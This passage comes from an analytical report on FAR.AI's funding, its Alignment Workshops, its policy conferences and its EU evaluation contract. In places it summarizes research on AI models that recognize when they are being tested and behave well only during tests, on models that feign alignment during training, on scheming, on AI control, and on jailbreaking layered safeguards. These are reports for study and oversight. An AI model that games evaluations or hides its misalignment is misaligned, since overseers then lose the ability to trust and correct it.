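FAR.AI has also handled money for researchers whom Ethan Perez mentors, although Perez had left for Anthropic. Besides the two grants in the table, Grantable lists a $400,100 payment from Manifold for Charity in 2023 for Perez's computing and other research expenses. The three total about $1.7 million.

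Good Ventures describes the people on these projects as independent researchers, and the money came from philanthropy, not from Anthropic. FAR.AI served as the institution through which donors could fund this research outside a company. But the arrangement also ties FAR.AI to an employee of Anthropic, whose models it ranks. This conflict is much weaker than a payment from Anthropic would be, but readers of the ranking should still know about it.

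### Testing companies and ranking them

FAR.AI charges developers market rates, where practical, for testing their unreleased models. It also calls its public ranking of models "independent" in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. An organization paid by developers might go easy on them. Even without changing any results, it could leave out an attack that a client handles badly or wait to test until the client has a better model.

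FAR.AI's main safeguard is its 10% limit on revenue from for-profit developers. In *We are committed to transparency*, it also promises to disclose in its publications when paid consulting has informed the research. Its leaders must approve every contract, and it says it has turned down contracts that would have restricted its right to publish. It may delay a publication to prevent harm, for instance while a company fixes a flaw, but not to protect a company from its competitors.

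These are good rules, but the limit is looser than it sounds because it rises with total revenue. In 2023 it would have allowed about $810,000 from developers. If FAR.AI recorded the whole September 2025 grant as revenue that year, the 2025 limit would be at least $2.9 million, slightly more than FAR.AI's total spending in 2023. A limit based on spending, or on average revenue over several years, would avoid these jumps.

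FAR.AI also promises to disclose what fraction of its revenue comes from consulting for developers, but its transparency page gives no figure. Without one, outsiders cannot check whether it keeps to the limit.

The need for access may put more pressure on FAR.AI than money does. Only a developer can give FAR.AI access to test a model before release, and a company that dislikes its ranking could withdraw that access. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that confidentiality agreements suppress public disclosure of vulnerabilities, and that even established organizations gain little advantage from their standing. FAR.AI signs such agreements too, so the public cannot compare what it tells its clients with what it publishes.

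The top two places on the first leaderboard went to companies that had already worked with FAR.AI, which gives some reason for suspicion. But FAR.AI used the same prepared attacks on every model, which left little room for favoritism once it had chosen them, and F5's separate index agreed with the result. FAR.AI could make its rankings easier to judge by stating next to each model whether its developer was a recent client.

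### The developers' fund

FAR.AI's grant from the AI Safety Fund raises a similar concern. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, set up the fund in late 2023 with philanthropic partners. The fund has raised over $10 million. FAR.AI received the grant for a project called "Quantifying the Safety-Adversary Gap in Large Language Models".

The Meridian Institute, an outside organization, originally managed the fund. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, took over. The donors are now closer to decisions about funding research on the companies' models.

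FAR.AI's 10% limit includes money from charities acting on behalf of developers, but FAR.AI does not say whether the AI Safety Fund counts as one. A grant of average size would probably fit within the limit. The funding also doesn't seem to have won Google favorable treatment, since Google helped start the fund and Gemini still ranked third of four. The more plausible danger is that researchers hoping for further grants will choose projects the companies like, which no ranking would reveal.

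AI Frontiers lists Gleave as an expert on the scientific panel for the EU's AI Act and as a board member of METR, which also evaluates AI models. FAR.AI tests models for the EU AI Office. Gleave could therefore end up advising on the regulation of companies that pay FAR.AI, or on questions that affect FAR.AI's contracts. His expertise is a good reason to have him on the panel, but FAR.AI's consulting policy does not mention its leaders' outside posts.

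### Assessments by donors and charity evaluators

Published assessments of FAR.AI are thin. Founders Pledge's *FAR AI* recommends it to donors as "a uniquely promising investment in long-term global safety", citing, among other reasons, its meetings between Western and Chinese scientists and its influence on research at major AI companies. But it gives no example of a company changing its research because of FAR.AI and doesn't estimate what a donation would achieve. Its supporting links lead mostly to FAR.AI's own posts and to news coverage. Founders Pledge is also a donor, so it is not entirely disinterested, though it also has reason to want its money well spent.

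Charity Navigator's *FAR AI, Inc* gives no rating because the site has not received the data it needs, so the missing rating is not evidence about the quality of FAR.AI's work. Coefficient Giving's published grant descriptions are only a few sentences long and do not explain why it chose FAR.AI or what results it expects. Coefficient Giving may well have examined FAR.AI carefully before committing $28.7 million, and publishing its reasoning would help other donors more than anything now available.

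## The Alignment Workshop series

The Alignment Workshops are invitation-only meetings, lasting a day or two, where machine-learning researchers, staff of leading AI companies and government officials discuss how to keep advanced AI safe. There have been eight since February 2023, five of them alongside NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, three of the main machine-learning conferences. Researchers already travel to these conferences from all over the world, so those who wouldn't make a long trip just for a safety meeting can attend by arriving a day or two early.

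### How FAR.AI took over the series

Researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Cambridge and New York University, not FAR.AI, organized the first Alignment Workshop, a two-day meeting in San Francisco for 80 machine-learning researchers, according to *Alignment Workshop talks* (Ngo, 2023). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in the opening talk, *Opening Remarks*, that the aim was to expose mainstream machine-learning researchers to ideas about alignment.

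Sutskever thought the workshop was necessary because researchers in two fields with related questions had barely spoken to each other. People in alignment had started by imagining a machine that could do science and engineering, and asked what would happen next. Machine learning had begun with similar ambitions in the 1940s and 1950s, but after decades of slow computers, its researchers had come to expect little progress. To someone struggling to make a program recognize tiny pictures of digits, talk of superintelligence sounded crazy. Sutskever considered that attitude reasonable in the 1990s but out of date by the late 2010s.

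FAR.AI hosted the second workshop in New Orleans in December 2023, as Tan (2024) reports in *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023*. Open Philanthropy paid for it with a grant made after August 2023, so FAR.AI probably took over the series in the second half of that year. The change was gradual. Richard Ngo, who had published the talks from San Francisco, gave the opening remarks in New Orleans, and Gleave's talk there, *AGI Safety*, names Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety as a co-organizer. Gleave later wrote in *AI in 2025* (2025) that "we held" the first workshop, but FAR.AI's page about it, *San Francisco Alignment Workshop*, credits researchers from companies and universities.

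The table combines the dates in FAR.AI's *Past Events* with its reports on the individual workshops.

| Place | Date | Attendance | Main themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | February 27–28, 2023 | 80 | Why alignment is a problem, learning from human feedback, interpretability |
| New Orleans | December 10–11, 2023 | 149 | Oversight, robustness, interpretability, governance |
| Vienna | July 21, 2024 | 129 | Safety guarantees, robustness, tests for dangerous capabilities |
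| Santa Cruz (Bay Area) | October 24–25, 2024 | 160 | Threat models, monitoring, governance, robustness |
| Singapore | April 23, 2025 | Over 150 | Robustness, control of misaligned models, governance |
| San Diego | December 1–2, 2025 | Over 300 | Safety cases, models that recognize tests, quality of benchmarks |
| London | March 2–3, 2026 | Over 200 | Standards, independent verification, oversight |
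| Seoul | July 6, 2026 | Nearly 200 | Reliability, measurement, open-weight models, regulation |

FAR.AI's events page, *Converging technical expertise to tackle AI Alignment*, listed no ninth workshop as of November 2026. The page now also invites policymakers and donors, whereas in December 2023 *What's New at FAR.AI* described the organization's workshops as mainly for machine-learning researchers.

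### How a workshop works

One participant wrote about the London workshop in detail. According to *London Alignment Workshop*, its program committee consisted of Gleave, Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois, and Nicolas Moës, who runs The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit.

Applicants fill in a form about their experience, what they hope to learn or get done, and whom they would like to meet. *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026), by a former physicist who had recently entered the field through a Cambridge fellowship, estimates that FAR.AI invited roughly 15% of the fellows who applied. The author knew of about four who got in. The fellowship accepts fewer than 1% of its applicants. Senior researchers and officials presumably have a much better chance of an invitation, so the 15% figure gives an idea of the competition among newcomers, not the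 workshop's overall acceptance rate.

FAR.AI's report, *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), lists an opening talk by Gleave, two keynotes, 12 main talks and 19 very short "lightning talks". Eight of the 34 talks came from London-based Google DeepMind, four from the UK AI Security Institute and two from the EU AI Office. The report lists none from OpenAI or Anthropic, although both companies had sent speakers to San Diego three months earlier.

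Participants also joined discussion groups and used an app to arrange private meetings. The newcomer had three or four of these meetings a day, plus many unplanned conversations over coffee and meals, and found them more valuable than the talks.

The newcomer's project was about unlearning, or removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model. When a model stops answering questions about a virus, tests of its answers cannot show whether it has lost the knowledge or only learned to withhold it. The newcomer therefore asked many attendees why researchers who look inside models usually study the activations, which change with every input, instead of the weights, which don't. Some attendees preferred activations. Others saw drawbacks in both and asked what exactly the project was trying to find out, which the newcomer found more useful than a direct answer. Two people independently recommended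 the same researcher, who criticized the project as if reviewing a paper. Another attendee suggested a possible collaboration after the fellowship.

Conversations are off the record by default. Journalists may attend, but they can report what someone tells them only with that person's explicit agreement. Speakers in the main room can choose to go on the record, and FAR.AI posts recordings of talks on YouTube. Outsiders can therefore see much of the formal program but almost none of the conversations, which the newcomer valued most.

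The format has varied. According to *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024), about 250 people came to an open social event after the Vienna workshop, and nearly 100 stayed the next day for an "unconference", a less formal meeting with 18 more lightning talks. The Singapore workshop included office hours. In Santa Cruz, participants spent one evening on what had gone wrong with SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor had just vetoed.

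Holding the workshop in different cities also changes who attends. The program committee for *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* consisted of professors from KAIST in South Korea and Fudan University in China. At the workshop, Jiayu Shen of Alibaba presented the Chinese company's public rules for its models, and Noam Brown of OpenAI spoke about testing.

A good program can also make the talks build on each other. FAR.AI's report on the Seoul talks, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), describes three about open-weight models. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face showed that models developed in China received about 75% of downloads among the site's 20 most-downloaded authors. Kellin Pelrine of FAR.AI then explained that closed models had become much harder to jailbreak over the past year, but that anyone could find and download a jailbroken copy of Google's Gemma 4 in 15 minutes. Pelrine argued for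 building safeguards into the model itself, since users can remove a filter around it.

Stella Biderman of EleutherAI presented one such safeguard. Her team removed material about bioweapons from a model's training data. Teaching the model this material afterwards by fine-tuning took more than ten times as much effort as undoing any other method. Biderman acknowledged that this works only for self-contained knowledge that a model can safely lack, which she thinks means CBRN knowledge and little else.

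### Persuading researchers in 2023

Speakers at the first workshop had to convince people that alignment was a problem. Sutskever argued that it becomes harder as training methods change. A speech recognizer learns from examples labeled by people, who can check what it is learning. A language model learns from huge amounts of internet text, and nobody knows exactly what it picks up. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, for example, had recently shown a strange personality that its makers had not intended. Reinforcement learning makes alignment harder still, because it finds creative solutions that people may not understand. Finally, a very capable system might behave well only to get through training, like someone who qualifies as a doctor but wants to be a YouTuber.

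In the next talk, *Aligning Massive Models* (2023), Jacob Steinhardt tried to connect failures in existing systems with those people feared in future systems. Other talks, such as Paul Christiano's "How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover", directly addressed the feared failures.

In New Orleans ten months later, Gleave recalled sensing some hesitation about Sutskever's message. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks after the earlier workshop, and a few months later the heads of several leading AI companies signed a statement comparing the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The organizers could now spend less time arguing that the subject deserved attention, and Ngo opened by asking for concrete research directions.

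Gleave proposed four directions, which were oversight, robustness, interpretability and governance, and explained why none is enough alone. Oversight means telling a system what good behavior is, so a robust system with poor oversight will reliably do the wrong thing. Developers are unlikely to get both oversight and robustness right on the first attempt, so they need interpretability to understand the failures. They also need governance, because a good method is useless if companies don't know about it or don't want to use it.

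The workshop still included some persuasion. Gleave asked the audience to imagine an AI no smarter than a person but 50 times faster, and showed a video in which people looked almost like statues, as they would to such a system.

### From dangers to measurements and standards

By 2024 several speakers were asking how to tell whether safety research was working. In Vienna, Nicholas Carlini said that a decade of research on adversarial attacks had produced thousands of papers but little progress. He urged alignment researchers to choose their problems more carefully and test their solutions better. Helen Toner said that the debate about AI governance still relied heavily on precaution and speculation, and needed clearer concepts and better evidence.

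Tests for dangerous capabilities seemed to offer some of that evidence, but they can underestimate a model if testers fail to elicit its best performance. At the Santa Cruz workshop, Beth Barnes of the evaluation group METR said that testers would have to get better at eliciting that performance before they could measure risk accurately (Tan, 2024, *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024*).

The 2025 workshops raised further doubts about tests. In Singapore, Kang presented a benchmark made from 40 real software systems with known security flaws, and the results showed that older tests had made AI agents look more dangerous than they were. *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) reports that the agents exploited flaws they had not been told about only 10% of the time, compared with over 50% on earlier benchmarks.

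Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported in San Diego that models increasingly recognized when someone was testing them. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) gives the rate as 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for an experimental model. A model that recognizes a test can behave well only until the test ends. Training it not to mention its suspicion might hide the problem without removing it.

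At the same workshop, Sam Bowman of Anthropic described a different way of judging safety, the safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Anthropic had spent six months on one for Claude Opus 4, collecting information from hundreds of people and examining nine ways the model might cause a catastrophe by sabotage. A safety case can combine many kinds of evidence, so it doesn't have to rely on a single test that the model might recognize as a test.

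In London, Gleave moved from measurements to standards, arguing that companies and governments cannot hold each other to account without a shared definition of a safe AI system. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, proposed independent verification organizations to check whether systems meet such a standard. Insurers, courts and government buyers could then give companies a reason to pass these checks. In New Orleans, she had proposed a national registry of AI systems, which would show a government which systems exist but not whether they are safe.

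The Seoul workshop showed that the field is far from having such a standard. Gleave wanted one that would assure a system's safety with more than 99% confidence, but serious failures are rare, so ordinary testing reveals little about them. For example, to be 95% confident that a coding agent deletes a company's live database in fewer than one task in 10,000, testers would need to watch it complete about 30,000 tasks without a deletion. Gleave therefore wants developers to build systems from parts that they can test separately.

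FAR.AI's red team now rarely gets past all the safeguards of a leading closed model, but it often finds that every layer fails except one. A test of the whole system would give the same result if all the layers worked, even though one new attack could completely break a system with only one working layer.

In Seoul, Brown described a cyber test that understated how much GPT-5.5 had improved on its predecessor. GPT-5.5 scored 82% and the older model 79%, although GPT-5.5 was much better in practice. The scores were close because the older model had longer to think. Brown recommended testing each model with several amounts of thinking time.

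The Seoul workshop also covered when governments should require safety evaluations. Laws often base this on the amount of computing that went into a model, because it is easy to measure. Myuhng-Joo Kim of Korea's AI safety institute argued that the amount of computing is a poor measure of risk. A small specialized model can be dangerous, and new tools can make an ordinary model riskier without changing its size. Kim would also consider a model's abilities and autonomy, the tools it can access, how widely people use it and how sensitive those uses are.

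The workshops shifted from persuasion to measurement, but the change was gradual and incomplete. The first workshop already included Ajeya Cotra's talk on why models that understand their situation make safety hard to measure, and Percy Liang's on standards for evaluating language models. Hobbhahn's figures quantified a problem that Cotra had raised almost three years earlier. Persuasion also continued in Singapore, where the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio spoke of his fear that his children and grandchild might not have a life in 10 or 20 years.

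Not everyone accepted the new measurements. Christopher Summerfield of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute compared studies of scheming by AI systems with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. He argued that circular methods might be misleading the AI researchers.

FAR.AI describes the change as a sign of a maturing field. That is plausible, since many of the dangers had become testable by 2025. The audience may also have changed. FAR.AI asks applicants about their interest in alignment, and people who already care about it don't need a talk on why it matters.

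### What the workshops achieve

Tan's report for FAR.AI calls the New Orleans workshop a catalyst that brought alignment into the mainstream, but its only evidence is the quality of the participants and their positive feedback. ChatGPT and GPT-4 are more likely causes of that shift. Bengio, the New Orleans keynote speaker, had once been skeptical about the risks, and the Singapore report attributes his change of mind to ChatGPT and later advances. The workshops may have helped some researchers act on a concern they already had, but nobody seems to have checked whether they did.

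FAR.AI does not appear to have published a survey of attendees or a list of papers, collaborations or career changes that resulted from the workshops. *Past Events* has three testimonials. Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind calls the workshop her "go-to event in alignment", and Brad Knox of the University of Texas calls it the most productive academic event he has attended, relative to the time it takes. Bengio praises FAR.AI's events in general. All three may be sincere, but none is an ordinary participant, since Dragan and Knox have both served on program committees and Bengio has given three of the keynotes.

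The newcomer's account is better evidence for a narrower claim. It describes specific benefits, including expert criticism and a clearer research question, and the author had no role in organizing the event. But it is one person's impression from the same month, and the collaboration was still only a possibility. The author had also entered AI safety before the workshop, so the workshop didn't bring them into the field.

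Jesse Hoogland launched Resolution, a new organization for theoretical alignment research, at the Seoul workshop. This suggests that people consider the workshops a good place to find an audience, though it isn't evidence that the workshops led to Resolution's creation.

An Alignment Workshop has no definite task, so its results are harder to trace than those of a meeting that has one. Its most important effect might be a conversation that changes a project two years later, which neither person would think to report. By contrast, FAR.AI held a small specialist workshop in April 2024 for scientists who had independently arrived at similar ideas about safety guarantees, and they produced a joint position paper.

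That difficulty is a good reason not to expect a neat list of results, but attendance is not a substitute for one. In its January 2026 funding announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, FAR.AI said as part of its track record that its events had "convened thousands" of researchers and policymakers. The five Alignment Workshops it had hosted by then had a combined attendance of about 890, and many people came more than once. The larger number may be right if it includes social events, seminars and policy conferences. However, a headcount gives more credit to an evening party for 500 people than to a two-day workshop for 150, which is a very different achievement.

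### Whether the workshops should be by invitation

Selecting attendees has advantages. The newcomer thought people were unusually willing to talk to a stranger partly because everyone had passed a strict selection process. Company employees and officials can speak more freely among people who have agreed to keep conversations private. A meeting of 200 is also small enough for participants to find the few people who know most about their problem, which would be much harder at a conference of thousands.

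One obvious risk for the series is that the same people keep talking to each other. *New Orleans Alignment Workshop* lists a talk by Stephen Casper, who studies the robustness of AI models, and he has been on the program at every workshop since. Hadfield has been on the program at five of the eight. In Vienna, Stuart Russell began *AI: What If We Succeed?* by warning that it would sound familiar to anyone who had attended another safety workshop the month before. Repeated speakers don't prove that the audience stays the same, and Casper and Hadfield may have had useful new things to say each time. But FAR.AI does not appear to publish how many participants are new.

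Inviting critics can reduce this danger, and the workshops have invited some. In London, besides Summerfield's talk, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued that much theoretical work on alignment was disconnected from how developers train real models. Zhijing Jin of the Max Planck Institute complained that the field neglected democratic values and harms to society. These are disagreements among people who think the risks deserve serious work. The San Francisco workshop may have reached beyond this group, because its organizers set out to invite researchers who had given the subject little thought. In a lightning talk there, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued that more intelligent agents behave less coherently, which casts doubt on the idea of a superintelligence pursuing a single goal.

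Exclusion also does more harm as the workshops become more important. The San Diego program included a panel of leading funders of alignment research, as well as safety researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For a young researcher, attending could lead to a grant or a job. People who don't attend can watch recordings of the talks, but they miss the introductions. An open social event like the one in Vienna is an inexpensive partial remedy, since it lets outsiders meet the participants without making the workshop larger.

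How selective the workshops should be depends on their purpose. If FAR.AI wants experts to agree on standards, it should choose people who know the subject and have the authority to act. If it wants to bring new researchers into the field, an application form that rewards existing interest in alignment will tend to exclude the people FAR.AI most needs to reach.

FAR.AI could use that form to help measure its results. Applicants already write down what they want to achieve and whom they want to meet, so FAR.AI could ask them six months later whether they did. It could also compare applicants who narrowly got a place with those who narrowly missed one. If the first group later published more joint papers or moved into safety research more often, that would be much better evidence of the workshops' value than a headcount. Open Philanthropy's grant for New Orleans came to about $1,100 per participant,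 so even a few lasting collaborations might justify the cost.

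## Conferences and technical work for governments

The Alignment Workshops are mainly for researchers, though some officials attend. To reach the people who write and enforce rules for AI, FAR.AI runs policy conferences in Washington, holds specialist meetings and tests models for governments. In its 2026 job notice *Research Lead*, it defines success as AI companies and governments changing how they act, and says publications are useful but "aren't the measure".

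### The Washington conferences

The first Technical Innovations for AI Policy conference took place on May 31 and June 1, 2025. FAR.AI organized it with three think tanks: RAND, the Center for a New American Security and the Foundation for American Innovation. More than 150 technical experts, researchers and policymakers came. Gleave argued in his opening remarks that technology had helped earlier policymakers solve seemingly intractable problems without giving up progress, and that it could do the same for AI.

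FAR.AI's summary, *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2025* (2025), describes several proposals that depend on technical work. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind suggested having trusted AI systems watch untrusted ones if people can no longer keep up, though she called this a stopgap. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that "auditing" covers hundreds of different activities. A law requiring an audit could therefore mean almost anything unless it specifies what the audit should establish and how to measure it.

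The second conference, on March 30 and 31, 2026, had the same partners and over 200 participants. FAR.AI ended its account of the first conference by calling viable technical solutions "within reach". Its account of the second, *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026), is gloomier and opens with the heading "Governing AI Requires Tools We Don't Yet Have".

Much of the pessimism was about tests. Anka Reuel of Stanford argued that many evaluations of AI agents cannot support the decisions that people base on them. One of her examples was OpenAI's use of the HealthBench test to support its claim that GPT-5 can help people make healthcare decisions. OpenAI never showed that a high score predicts better results for patients. Her other example was an agent that screens people for benefits with a reported accuracy of 90%. Given the uncertainty in that estimate, the true figure could be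 anywhere from 72% to 100%. Even if it were exactly 90%, an official would not know from it whether the errors mostly deny help to people who qualify or approve people who don't.

Patricia Paskov of RAND pointed out that existing rules assess one model at a time, although agents increasingly deal with each other. In her preliminary results, agents approved 5% of requests that violated their policy. The rate rose to 11% when the researchers prompted for coercion and to 14% when they prompted for persuasion.

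Writing good tests into rules also takes time. Ze Shen Chin of the AI Standards Lab compared two routes in the EU. The formal standards process for the AI Act began in 2021 and missed deadlines in April and August 2025. A smaller group of expert chairs led the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which began in September 2024 and won official approval one day before the obligations it covers took effect. Chin argued that standards bodies have to trade speed against consensus, precision and strength of enforcement, and that the formal process tends to be slower. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to get jailbreak research into a standard, because the attacks can change within months.

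FAR.AI also presented its persuasion tests at the conference. Gemini 3 Pro had done badly in them, but Kellin Pelrine reported that the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never complied with the extreme requests.

FAR.AI plans its first European edition for February 4, 2027, in Brussels, six months after the European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers. It will return to Washington on April 15 and 16.

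### Tracking where chips are

The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips, but officials have trouble tracking chips after their first sale. At both conferences, US Representative Bill Foster argued for chips with built-in location verification.

One way to do this uses the time a message takes to travel. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered, and the delay limits how far away it can be, since no signal travels faster than light:

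*distance ≤ (speed of light × round-trip time) / 2*

Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur sends a message to a chip and gets a reply 10 milliseconds later. Light travels about 300,000 kilometers a second, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away and cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply could mean that the chip is far away or that the network is busy. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is in an approved region, but it cannot pinpoint a missing one.

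FAR.AI's summaries give Foster's case for the idea but none of the objections to it. If a smuggler disconnects a chip from the internet, the missed checks raise an alarm, but the chip keeps working. Someone who extracts the secret key could have another machine answer the checks from an approved place. A chip that never leaves an approved country can still do work over the internet for a customer in a restricted one.

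In 2025 Foster also proposed hardware-enforced licenses that a chip's owner would have to renew periodically to keep the chip running. This would deal with the disconnected chip but create a bigger problem, because whoever issues the licenses, or a hacker who broke into the licensing system, could shut down other people's data centers. Foreign customers would have good reason to look for chips without such a switch. Location checks alone are much less intrusive, so the case for them is stronger.

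By the 2026 conference, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had passed the Chip Security Act almost unanimously. Foster described location verification as the technology that makes the bill workable.

### Checking a model without seeing its weights

Governments that set rules for AI models also have to check that developers follow them, but developers don't want to hand over their models' weights, which are highly valuable to competitors and foreign spies. On May 17, 2026, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought more than 100 researchers and engineers to San Francisco to discuss how outsiders could check claims about a model without getting its weights. In *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), its report on the meeting, FAR.AI suggests starting by checking whether the model now running is the same one that testers evaluated.

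Users currently have no reliable way to tell which version of an AI model they are using. Ben Bucknall of Oxford explained in Washington that companies may switch between versions, serve compressed copies at busy times or update a model without notice. A safety test of last month's version may therefore be of little use in judging today's.

A developer could begin by publishing a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model but does not reveal the weights. The developer would then have to show that the answers come from the model with that fingerprint.

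Confidential computing does this with special hardware. The processor records which software and model it has loaded, runs them in an encrypted environment and signs a report that an outsider can check. Some processors already have these features. But the outsider has to trust the manufacturer and how it handles the signing keys, and the hardware offers limited protection against a skilled attacker who can physically open the machine. Current versions are also generally unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

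Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics instead of trust in the manufacturer. The developer's computer produces an answer and a proof that the answer came from running the model with the published fingerprint on the given input. Anyone can check the proof without learning the model's weights. The drawback is that producing a proof has historically taken many orders of magnitude more computation than producing the answer. Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois told the workshop that this gap had been narrowing over the previous two years. Real-time proofs for leading models now look plausible within a few years.

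A simpler approach is to run the model again. The developer keeps a log of inputs and outputs, and a trusted party with secure access to the weights reruns a random sample. If the developer has used a different model for a share *q* of the answers, and the checker reruns *n* of them, the chance of missing every substitution is

*(1 − q)ⁿ*

If 1% of the answers were substituted, a sample of 300 would miss them all only about 5% of the time, assuming the log is complete and substituted answers look different from genuine ones.

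It also assumes that an honest rerun gives the same answer, which is hard to ensure. Computers round numbers, so adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in a different order can change the last digit of the result. In a language model, small differences like this can lead to a different word and then a different sentence. Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that overcomes these problems.

All three methods rely on computers inside the developer's data center, where a hostile government that controls the building might tamper with them. Sensors that measure power use from outside are harder to fool in some ways, and they could help tell broad kinds of work apart. They give only a rough picture, but that can be an advantage between rival countries because it reveals fewer commercial secrets. Mauricio Baker of RAND outlined another option, in which a data center proves what is in its computers' memory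 or proves that it has erased that memory. If the memory is full of data chosen by an inspector, it has no room for a hidden program.

These tools could also help companies or countries that would slow down AI development only if their rivals did too. Each side would need evidence that the others were keeping to the agreement. Providing this evidence is much harder than checking a chatbot's version, because it means verifying how developers train models, including any training they try to hide.

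Auditors may also need to keep their tests secret from developers. A test about biological weapons may contain sensitive or even classified material, and a developer that sees the questions could train its model to pass. Koen van der Veen of OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, described audits in which the developer never sees the test and the auditor never sees the model. The idea has gone beyond workshop discussions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) covers an audit that involved Google DeepMind and cites a joint technical report on "double blind" evaluations as its primary source. Miles Brundage of AVERI, which took part, said the organization had received no compensation. AVERI accepts credits for using leading AI companies' models but takes no cash from those companies, a stricter rule than FAR.AI's 10% limit.

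Even perfect verification would only prove which model ran or what the test results were. If the test was as weak as the ones Reuel criticized, a regulator would learn little from a verified score, so testing has to improve along with verification. After the workshop, its organizers offered quick grants for verification research, but much of the technology is not ready for large-scale use.

### Other specialist meetings

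FAR.AI holds some smaller meetings for researchers, such as a February 2026 workshop on deception that about 25 attended. It also co-hosts ControlConf with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. The UK AI Security Institute also co-hosted the London meeting in March 2025, and the Berkeley meeting in April 2026 drew 200 researchers, engineers and policy professionals.

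Other events are for people who influence policy but don't make it. In November 2025, FAR.AI and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism held a half-day workshop in Washington for journalists only. According to *From Discovery to Deployment*, the speakers included former White House AI advisers Ben Buchanan and Dean Ball, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic.

FAR.AI has also taken part in events alongside the UN General Assembly. Gleave moderated a panel on AI safety there in 2025, according to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. In September 2026, FAR.AI held its own meeting in New York, where UN officials, AI developers and counterterrorism experts discussed radicalization and CBRN risks from language models. FAR.AI's own tests cover similar subjects.

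### The European Commission contract

FAR.AI's most direct government work is for the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Act lets the office monitor compliance and evaluate models. The Commission can then ask a developer to reduce a risk or restrict the model's availability.

This takes more specialists than the office has. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that just over 40 of the office's staff work in the AI safety unit, and that most of them have technical backgrounds. The Commission therefore looked for contractors in six areas. Technopolis Group, for example, won the work on sociotechnical risks.

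On February 2, 2026, FAR.AI announced that it would lead the consortium for CBRN risks. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the main partners are SecureBio, which studies biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on AI governance and risk modeling. GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp are subcontractors. FAR.AI will also test models for harmful manipulation, as a subcontractor on another part of the tender.

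The announcement does not give the contract's value. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the whole tender at €9.08 million, and a procurement adviser's forum post, *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, listed €1.8 million of this for CBRN. By July the estimate for the whole tender had risen to €9.33 million, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a listing on the Romanian procurement site licitatia.ro. The contract's final price may therefore differ from €1.8 million.

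The contract pays an estimated €600,000 a year for three years, divided among six organizations. That is much less than FAR.AI's largest grant from Coefficient Giving, which averages $9.6 million a year. The contract is more valuable to FAR.AI as a way to get involved in regulation than as income.

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, lists what the contractors have to deliver. They start by holding workshops with the AI Office to work out how a disaster might happen and at what point a model's help would become unacceptable. To take an invented example, they might imagine someone with a biology degree trying to grow a dangerous virus, list the steps where that person would get stuck, and decide how much help with those steps is too much. The scenario has to come before the test because a high score on a biology exam is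 alarming only if the exam covers those steps.

The contractors then build new tests that only the Commission may see, fit existing public tests into the same framework, and write a standard procedure for reporting results. Keeping some tests private makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass them. The Commission can also order more complex studies, including red-teaming and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. The work also includes regular briefings on new models, incidents and safeguards.

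SecureBio (2026) says its share of the work is to adapt existing tests such as its Virology Capabilities Test, write new ones for threats they don't cover, and measure how human experts do on the same questions. The human scores matter because a model that gets 40% on a very hard test may still beat most virologists. SecureBio had previously won a contract for similar tests from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

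The division of labor makes sense because FAR.AI is best known for getting past safeguards, and its partners know more about what an attacker could do with the answers. FAR.AI built its own leaderboard without that expertise.

### The planned governance team

In January 2026, FAR.AI announced a technical governance team meant to work on how to check developers' claims, the same problem the San Francisco workshop addressed. FAR.AI does not appear to have announced the team's launch since.

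Such a team could provide help that neither the conferences nor the EU contract provides. A conference gives an official two days with technical experts, and the contract covers only a few kinds of risk in one jurisdiction. Permanent staff could help officials turn a promising method into a workable requirement, for example by deciding how many answers an inspector should rerun and who pays for the computing.

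### Evidence that governments use the work

The EU contract is the best evidence that a government values FAR.AI's expertise, because the Commission chose the consortium through a public tender and SecureBio confirms FAR.AI's leading role. The contract is weaker evidence that FAR.AI has changed policy, since no published decision about a model appears to be based on the consortium's work so far.

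FAR.AI also reports working with the UK AI Security Institute and with a consortium run by NIST, the US standards agency. Researchers from the institute worked with FAR.AI on the study of layered safeguards, which confirms that link. The NIST link means less by itself, because the consortium had more than 200 members when it started in 2024.

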